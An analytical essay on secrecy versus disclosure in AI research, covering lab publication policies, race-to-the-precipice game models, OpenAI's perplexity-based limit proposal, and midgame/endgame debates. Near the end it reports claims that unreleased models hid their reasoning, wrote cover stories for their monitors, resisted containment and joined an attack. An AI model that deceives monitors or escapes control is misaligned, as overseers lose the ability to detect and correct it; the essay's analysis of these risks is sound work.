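Frontier labs have disclosed much less about how they decide. OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but didn't say how it would decide what to withhold. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to sell products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the prospect of review affected which projects people were willing to start. If this one person's account is typical, a company can have an elaborate review in which no one is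 responsible for judging whether a result is dangerous.

Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it generally doesn't publish capability research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. The word "generally" leaves room for case-by-case decisions. Anthropic didn't explain in that statement who makes them or how a researcher could challenge one.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, made six recommendations on publishing AI research. It asked authors to discuss the possible harmful consequences of their work, and research leaders to consider those consequences early and praise staff who identify them. It also asked conferences to consider them in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. Early review is probably the most useful, because a team can change direction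 more easily before it has a finished result and a deadline. Reviewers may need to understand more than the paper, because findings can also do harm indirectly by increasing hype or worsening a race between developers, as Richardson, an independent researcher who worked with Harvard's AI safety group on advice for labs, points out.

In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to discuss possible negative effects on society and to describe safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "no" and give a reason, and reviewers can refer a paper to specialists in research ethics. The checklist encourages authors to think about consequences, but it comes too late to keep anything secret, because AI researchers routinely post their papers online before any reviewer sees them, as Axios noted in 2018. Only the authors and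 their employer can stop a hazardous paper from coming out, though a conference can reject it.

### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Default | Who decides | Appeal | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Secret, with exceptions | MIRI, by explicit decision | None described | No fixed date |
| Conjecture | Secret if it might advance capabilities | All members, plus the coordinator or outsiders | Coordinator settles disputes about adding people | No fixed date; quarterly policy review |
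| Anthropic | Capability research usually unpublished | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Partnership on AI | Publish and discuss consequences | Authors, research leaders and reviewers | None described | Not covered |
| NeurIPS | Publish and complete a checklist | Authors, then the conference | Authors can answer reviewers | Not covered |
| The "exfohazard" rule | Keep what a worried colleague shares | The colleague | None | When the listener would have known anyway |

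The procedures that allow secrecy are much better at starting it than at ending it. Conjecture's trusted outsiders, for example, can stop a release that all the members want, but no one can ask them to overrule a single member who objects. An appeal would be more useful if it could also permit a release. A researcher who thinks a colleague is wrongly blocking a safety result could take the case to a few people outside the project, who would promise confidentiality and decide by majority vote.

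Of the procedures in the table, only the informal "exfohazard" rule ties secrecy to how long a result is likely to stay secret, and it relies on each listener's guess. Conjecture checks its access lists every quarter, but a project stays secret until someone proposes a change and everyone agrees. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers has a time limit, but it is meant to protect a competitive lead.

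A lab could instead give each secret an end date, based on how long it expects others to take to rediscover the result, and publish on that date unless a majority of a small review group votes to extend the secrecy. Members who wanted to keep a result secret would have to make the case again before each extension. The group would also meet early if another team published the result. For the few results that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the lab could reverse the default and keep them secret unless four out of five members voted for release.

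## What rivals learn about each other's progress

Labs keep secret both their results and how advanced they are. A rival can't build anything from knowing how far along another lab is, but it may act differently. A company that learns it is a month behind might skip a round of safety tests to catch up, while one that learns it is two years behind might stop trying. Two mathematical models of technology races examine the effects of such reactions, and in both, more knowledge about progress can increase the danger.

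### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams that are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four other quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *μ* measures how much capability matters. When it is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners.
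- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, its capability minus its level of safety, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

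Two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowered its safety by a small amount *d* would raise its chance of winning by *d*/2. But it would win half the time anyway, so it would also raise its risk of causing a disaster by *d*/2 and gain nothing overall. In general, each team sets *s* to *μ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller.

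If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2 in this example. The general formula is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams cut corners because they will probably lose otherwise, while stronger teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of a disaster is one in three.

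If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can raise its level of safety only as far as the size of its lead. If it went further, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The average chance of a disaster is now 5/12, or about 42%.

Whether public information raises or lowers the risk depends on the gap between the teams. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader's chance of causing a disaster is 25% when capabilities are private and 70% when they are public. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5, the chance falls from 10% when they are private to zero when they are public, because the leader sees that the other team can't catch up. Public information is worse on average here because close races are common and very dangerous.

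The same formulas give the chance of a disaster for larger numbers of teams, still with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When five teams compete, hiding their capabilities from each other barely changes the risk at these values, because the race is already very dangerous. Secrecy helps much more when capability matters a lot. For two teams with *μ* = 10, the risk of disaster is about 1% if capabilities are private and 10% if they are public. The risk is higher when capabilities are public because a disaster then only requires the teams to be close in capability, whereas in the private case both must be weak, which is rare.

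Armstrong and colleagues call this a special case of an information hazard, but they also found that public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and the teams don't dislike each other much. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, for example, the risk for two teams is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two competing states but let the weaker one win sometimes. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

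exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The new quantity, decisiveness (*m*), measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A side with a lead of 0.3 wins about 57% of the time at *m* = 1 and 95% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* approaches infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. When decisiveness is high, close races are more dangerous, so public information is riskier than private information. When decisiveness is low, a small sacrifice of safety gains a state little even in a close race. Public information is then safer because it stops weak states from taking risks without knowing their rivals' capabilities. In the main simulation,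 with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two effects balance at a decisiveness of about *m* = 6, where a lead of a tenth of the capability range wins about 70% of the time.

The difference can be small even when decisiveness is extreme. For the same *μ* and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. The race is still at least as safe when developers don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its own, but developers can't choose to forget what they know.

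Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But most of the American build-up, which passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after the United States had learned the Soviet number, so ignorance can explain only the start of it.

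Sputnik is their example of the danger in a close race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. Afterwards the United States hurried, failed with a launch in December and succeeded in January. The case shows that a public demonstration can speed up a rival, but it is weaker evidence on whether the rival takes dangerous risks. In both cases it also mattered whether the other side could believe what it was told, and a satellite overhead is much harder to fake than a boast about factories.

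### How well the models fit 2026

Neither model was designed for today's AI industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, though most were probably never close to the lead. A realistic number of serious competitors is somewhere between two and 72, and in the table above, secrecy is nearly useless with just five.

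Both models also assume a single winner, but several companies now sell comparable systems and none has won the race. The assumption would fit better if one company's AI systems sped up that company's research so much that nobody could catch up. Until then, every developer that tests or releases a powerful model adds some risk, including those that are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety gets more weight, partly because each state bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness.

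Decisiveness is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high in established ones or in the final stages of a race. Pretraining looks fairly decisive, because labs know that more computing power and better methods reliably improve prediction. But a weaker lab could still find a simple insight the others missed and overtake them.

The models also treat the information available to competitors as fixed, but developers choose what to reveal. They may exaggerate their progress to frighten rivals or keep quiet to avoid provoking them. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so how much rivals know depends partly on the race.

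The least realistic assumption is that competitors can't make agreements. Each team chooses its level of safety alone and can't promise to be careful on condition that the others are. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by interfering with trust-building. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to later research. By late 2026, however, the heads of leading labs were publicly discussing how to limit the pace of development, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

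### A number that labs could share

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures to give labs a common measure on which to base common limits. Pachocki thought this was more urgent than hiding OpenAI's position from competitors. Lower scores mean better prediction, and they had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

Today's capability tests would be a poor basis for such limits because models outgrow them. Most of these tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 already had top scores on many older ones. Perplexity can measure weak and strong models on the same scale, and it can show progress before anyone knows which new abilities it will bring.

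Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development, based on perplexity and other measurements, and states what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Further limits would follow. Sam Altman supported the proposal, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters also found no indication of who would verify that a lab had met the conditions.

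### Whether the scores are comparable

A perplexity score depends on the test text. Pachocki tested models on OpenAI's own code, which he acknowledges is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Other labs use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data.

Log-perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same page, and each makes errors that total 90. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and about 1.13. This problem may affect OpenAI's own graph, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured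 it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the access to OpenAI's test set a special case. He suggested that labs with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the text file instead of the number of tokens.

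That would fix the tokenizer problem but not the choice of text. If labs published a common test set, developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would improve without their models getting better. A trusted outside body could keep the test set private and run it on each lab's models, but it would need access to models that labs haven't released. A limit on each lab's own progress may not require comparisons between labs at first. Mowshowitz argues that figures for successive models from the same lab would already be useful without them.

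### What a limit on perplexity would miss

A lab can also make a model more capable after pretraining, for instance by training it to reason at length. Pachocki himself points out that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart, so Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

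In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, the alignment researcher Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

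If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress by less, because labs that couldn't improve their base models would spend more on everything else. Ivanov isn't sure his result transfers, and nobody has observed what happens under a cap. Gains from post-training might also run out if the base model never improved.

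These objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, pointed out that perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power. A lab can evade a computing limit by finding a more efficient way to train, but a better training method lowers perplexity even when the amount of computing stays the same.

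Setting a perplexity limit would still require guesswork, because perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Perplexity also has an unknown minimum, since some text is impossible to predict perfectly. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so an apparently cautious step from one limit to the next might allow a large gain.

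### Who has followed

By 30 November, Microsoft had published its figure and Anthropic had not. Hindustan Times asked whether developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division would also have to agree, according to International Business Times. Mowshowitz asked Google to publish its score. He asked Anthropic to either publish its score or explain why it thinks the measure is poor, since it has said it prefers tests of capabilities.

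Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thinks the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic probably contains equivalent scores, though he has no private information. He also argues that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI chose to publish its own. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI may have published them despite a real disadvantage to itself, as Pachocki's post suggests, and a company in a different position might lose more.

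Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait. It had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, and securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December. Investors might also ask why an important number was missing from its prospectus. Anthropic said there that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A few weeks of silence is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would join an agreement, but the legal explanation would be much weaker if the silence lasted well past mid-December.

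### Agreements need disclosure

The race models can show what an agreement would be worth, though neither includes one. In one example, the two teams again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, but enmity is 0.5, so each gets some benefit if the other succeeds. With public capabilities and no agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the other team. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

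The weaker team could do better still by breaking its promise. If it secretly reduced its safety to 0.69, its score would be 0.51 against the leader's 0.50, and its expected payoff would be 0.69 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it has little reason to keep its own promise unless it can check what the other team is doing. Parties to nuclear agreements have needed verification for much the same reason. To verify the promise, the leader must be able to see its rival's precautions as well as its capability.

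An agreement also has to leave the weaker team better off. At maximum enmity, that team gets nothing from a rival's success, however safe, so it has no reason to sign once it knows it is behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Developers could also promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this approach with the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the two-team example with *μ* = 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23% while capabilities remain public. Hiding capabilities without reducing enmity lowers it only to 33%.

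The case for keeping progress secret weakens as an agreement becomes more likely, but OpenAI had to act before it knew whether one was possible. If no limit follows, competitors will have learned how far along OpenAI is and may speed up. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that sharing test results before a model's release could have this effect, since competitors might rush out their own models and spend less time on safety. However, OpenAI's rivals could already learn a lot by using its products, so the additional harm comes mostly from what it revealed about unreleased models.

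Disclosing perplexity also reveals relatively little sensitive information, whereas other forms of cooperation require revealing more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of estimating how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Working on this together might require the country to describe its infrastructure to a rival who could attack it.

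Labs could further limit what rivals learn by telling different people different things. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests high thresholds to avoid sharing granular information. For perplexity, an independent body would see each lab's exact score and announce only whether the lab had crossed the agreed limit. Competitors would then learn much less about who was a month ahead, the information that makes a close race dangerous. But the body would have to find out about every large model a lab trains, including those used only internally, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't identify who could do that.

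## Midgame and endgame: does the answer change as powerful AI gets closer?

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he thought agreeing on limits had become urgent. Many AI safety researchers think secrecy in general should depend on timing, which they describe in terms borrowed from chess. In the early game, which ended around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, few people outside the field took an interest in AI. In the midgame, AI is a mainstream interest, but transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) is not imminent. In the endgame, developers believe that they are building transformative AI and that it is near.

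In the midgame, safety researchers can explore new ideas, and much of their work is practice for systems that don't exist yet. In the endgame, they can't count on having time to invent new methods unless AI does most of the inventing, so they mostly apply existing methods to the models they have. A researcher who planned in 2023 for four more years of midgame would expect the endgame to begin around 2027.

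Because the definition depends on what developers believe, the endgame can start at one company before another, and outsiders may not notice. Those beliefs can also be wrong.

### The case for publishing in the midgame

The argument for publishing safety results until the endgame has four steps:

1. In the midgame, no single group can solve the alignment problem alone.
2. A group that hides its partial results gives up outside criticism and collaboration, so it has to complete the solution alone.
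3. A group that hides partial results in the midgame will therefore probably fail.
4. In the endgame, one group might be able to complete a solution, or even build transformative AI, by itself. Secrecy makes sense only then.

People who accept this argument can still favour keeping a major capability breakthrough secret, whenever it occurs, but they doubt that a safety researcher should be working on one.

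No group seems able to solve the problem alone in the midgame, because it would have to bring most of the world's best researchers into one project, and no safety organisation has come close. MIRI, a small group, tried with a secret research programme and largely abandoned it in 2020, though the programme might also have failed in public. This limit becomes less certain as AI systems take over research, because a company with few human researchers could then do the work of a very large group.

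The second step is too strong. A team can get criticism from twenty people without publishing its work. But it loses the help of people it doesn't know, including whoever might have had the missing idea, and the readers it chooses are likely to share its assumptions.

The third step assumes that the purpose of secrecy is to finish first. A group may instead hide a result to slow everyone down, which gives other safety researchers more time even if the group never solves anything. Whether the delay is worth the lost help depends on how much the result would speed up capabilities compared with safety. The argument therefore works well for results that hardly help capabilities but is little guide to results that help them a lot.

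### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about some results. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he uses "endgame safety" to mean work that people can do only at the last moment, when they have dangerously powerful algorithms in front of them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) For example, nobody can check what a bug in each line of an AGI's source code would do until the code exists.

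Colleagues sometimes ask Byrnes how he expects AGI to work. He declines to answer because his opinions are either wrong or likely to help people build it sooner. When they protest that the answer would help their safety research, he tells them that they are trying to do endgame safety too early. Suppose he knows a fact X that is a key ingredient of AGI and would let a colleague work out a safety idea Y. Somebody will publish X sooner or later, and the colleague can work out Y then. In the meantime, the colleague can do plenty of safety research that doesn't require X and prepare for several possible answers. If a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y, with more time because competitors don't have X.

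This advice depends on how long Y takes. Byrnes himself explains that researchers in the endgame will be short of time, because a less careful competitor may be close behind and conceptual research can take years however many people a lab hires. If Y takes three years and AGI arrives one year after somebody publishes X, the colleague who waited for X will finish two years too late. Sharing X early would help only if it gave the colleague a longer head start than it gave the people building AGI. Byrnes's policy therefore works best when X would speed up AGI a lot and researchers could work out Y quickly.

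One commenter on the post replied that in the endgame there will be no information hazards, because everyone will know the important secrets or it will be too late to keep them. On this view, safety researchers would get more done if they could work as though the endgame had already arrived. Byrnes objects to hurrying towards it. He says that bringing the endgame forward by some number of years is like having all the safety researchers hibernate for that long and then go back to work. Another commenter pointed out that safety research needs some progress in capabilities, since it would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stopped improving in 2007, but thought the field was nowhere near stalling for that reason.

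There are better reasons for wanting an early endgame. If computing power accumulates before an important idea is discovered, the discovery could cause a sudden jump, whereas discovering it earlier would lead to slower progress. Byrnes thinks this argument requires too much guesswork about which obstacle will be overcome last, and he suspects that the world already has more than enough computing power. A third commenter suggested that delay could reduce the share of automated research spent on safety. If three companies have the best models and one uses its AI researchers entirely for safety, that share is about a third. If five more companies that care less about safety catch up before the endgame, it falls to an eighth. The commenter admitted that this relies on several doubtful assumptions, including that AI systems will be good at alignment research before they are dangerous.

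### What early openness does to the final race

In his 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom expects the short-term effects of publication to be mostly good, because more people can use and improve the technology. In the long term, he worries that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could leave a smaller gap between developers when advanced AI arrives. As in the race models, the leader could then have less time to take precautions before a rival caught up.

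Bostrom sees fewer problems with openness about safety methods and developers' goals. He also notes a conflict of interest between generations. People alive today may benefit from faster progress, since they could otherwise die before advanced AI cures their diseases, while future generations have more to gain from a careful transition.

Most midgame papers probably have little direct effect on who leads at the end, because methods go out of date quickly. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it halves six times in four years, and one trick published at the start hardly matters by the end. Openness could still have a lasting effect if it helped new companies enter the field and they were still competing in the endgame.

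People on Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of this debate hold that a group must learn to keep secrets before it needs to. A lab that has always published has no rules about who may know what, and its staff have built their careers on papers. RAND's researchers similarly advised starting early on secure buildings and vetting. This is a good argument for practising on a few results, but a much weaker one for hiding everything, since a lab can learn to handle secrets without having many. A habit of secrecy may also be hard to break, which matters if the endgame turns out to be the wrong time for it.

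### The danger of a secret endgame

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety. He wrote in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025 that he had changed his mind.

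Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, even while they use the system to automate their own research, because they will fear public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. He thinks they will probably tell the White House, however, because a president who was in on the secret will regard a later whistleblower as a traitor.

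As a result, a few dozen people would have to determine whether the most powerful AI in the world could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. They would consult few outside experts, because each one could leak information. Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that make a system hide them from those that don't. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce several. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is safe.

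If they succeeded in aligning it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. Kokotajlo once thought the answer was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks even good people would be tempted to misuse that power. For instance, they might fear a trial for the reckless decisions they had made along the way and ask their AI how to avoid one.

This directly challenges the fourth step of the midgame argument. Even if one group could finish alone, nobody outside it could check whether it had, and a mistake at that point may be impossible to correct.

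It isn't obvious that a company could keep such a project secret, but it might be possible. Satellite images show data centres, but not whether they are serving customers or running internal research. Investors want to see products, though they might keep funding a company that sold only its weaker models. Hundreds of employees would know about the project, but one who spoke out would have trouble convincing people because the industry has already made so many exaggerated claims. AI workers also make secrecy easier, because they can't go home or meet a journalist, and a company can read everything they write and erase their memories.

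### Kokotajlo's compromise and its critics

Under Kokotajlo's compromise, companies would keep their model weights private so that terrorists can't get them. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and could watch and criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study those systems and criticise the safety case, the developer's written argument that it isn't endangering anyone.

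Kokotajlo is less confident about specific policies, but he suggests several. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once its models reached agreed benchmark scores, a company would keep a public list of its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was using internally, and it would let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He thinks this could bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of these systems. Executives would still make the decisions, but many more people could point out their mistakes.

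Critics of disclosure mainly worry that it would help competitors. Kokotajlo argues that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China will learn about the project through spying. But American companies are probably worse at spying on each other than foreign governments are at spying on them. Internal scores, access to models and talkative employees could together show competitors which research direction works, help them raise money and let them distil the models. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the policy should be judged as a rule for every company. Then the main question is whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more of it on safety. People in the industry may already know roughly what is going on, in which case disclosure mostly informs everyone else.

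Even a disclosure rule that applied to every company could favour the reckless ones. Companies that are careful about safety may also have better security, so they would have more secrets to lose. Ideally, careful developers would learn what reckless ones know without revealing their own secrets, but that can't happen under a rule that requires everyone to disclose.

Misuse seems easier to manage. Ten thousand researchers are few compared with the public, and with help from AI, staff could read perhaps one in a thousand of their conversations. But nobody knows how the public would react. Public pressure might make companies spend more on safety, or spend the money on lawyers and public relations instead.

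The disagreement is largely about how much harder rivals would race if they knew more. Kokotajlo's claim that they are already racing nearly as hard as they can is plausible for companies that spend everything they can raise on computing. It is less plausible if labs are negotiating limits, because they would then have some restraint to abandon. But negotiations also strengthen the case for disclosure, since agreements on limits depend on it.

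### Has the endgame begun?

Byrnes wrote that the endgame might already have started, since nobody could be sure that AGI required any more important insights. He didn't believe it had, but he wanted somebody to plan for the possibility. By late 2026, the evidence for that possibility was much stronger.

Many developers talk as if the endgame is close. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026). In the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI can't yet create the next generation of models by itself but might soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same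 Song, New Ticker*. Companies benefit when their products sound powerful, so statements like these are weak evidence on their own.

A statement to investors carries more legal risk. On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing that it had met a safety-policy threshold that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

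The evaluators at METR had by then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

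One weakness of the figures is that they cover tasks that are easy to measure, and METR thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews and is hard to reconcile with a company improving its models only twice as fast. METR also found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. At OpenAI, Pachocki attributes the rapid pretraining gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although OpenAI reports that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models.

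Anthropic, at least, seems to be in or very close to the endgame as defined by developers' beliefs. The midgame argument depends instead on whether one group could finish alone. A leading lab might now be able to build transformative AI by itself, but these figures give no evidence that it could also make that AI safe without help.

### The models that labs have not released

On 24 November Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Her sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that researchers had no technical solution. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models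 for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports part of what they say. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, which are used to check proofs by computer, said they had verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). This is good evidence of the model's ability, but not evidence about whether anyone can control it.

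OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. On 18 November it had said that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on 17 November, a week before the article.

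According to Business Today, researchers warned in the Axios article that internal use has its own risks. Unreleased models had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does little about a model that escapes by itself. Fewer people can also discover that the model is deceptive.

### What each view recommends now

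The midgame argument permits secrecy in the endgame because a single group could then complete a safety solution. If Mills's sources are right that no lab knows how to control its best models, no group has reached that point. A lab that hides its safety results still loses criticism it needs. People who accept the argument should therefore keep publishing safety work, even if they now want the methods for building the models kept secret.

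Byrnes advises outside researchers to keep quiet about any missing ingredient they think they have found, and to start on the safety work that published ingredients have made possible. He advises safety teams inside the labs to do the work that depends on the labs' own secrets. He was counting on a company with a secret lead to use it to slow down. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. This slows development somewhat, but probably far less than conceptual research needs. The article also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one.

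Bostrom's analysis favours sharing safety methods and protecting the training methods that keep a careful developer ahead, with capabilities somewhere in between. Those who wanted an early habit of secrecy can point to the Axios article. More than two dozen people described the debates behind it, so labs may not be able to keep much quiet when they need to.

Kokotajlo warned about labs reserving their best models for internal use. He wants the labs to publish what the models can do, explain why they think it is safe to run them, and let outsiders test both claims. His demand that employees be free to speak now has some political support. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

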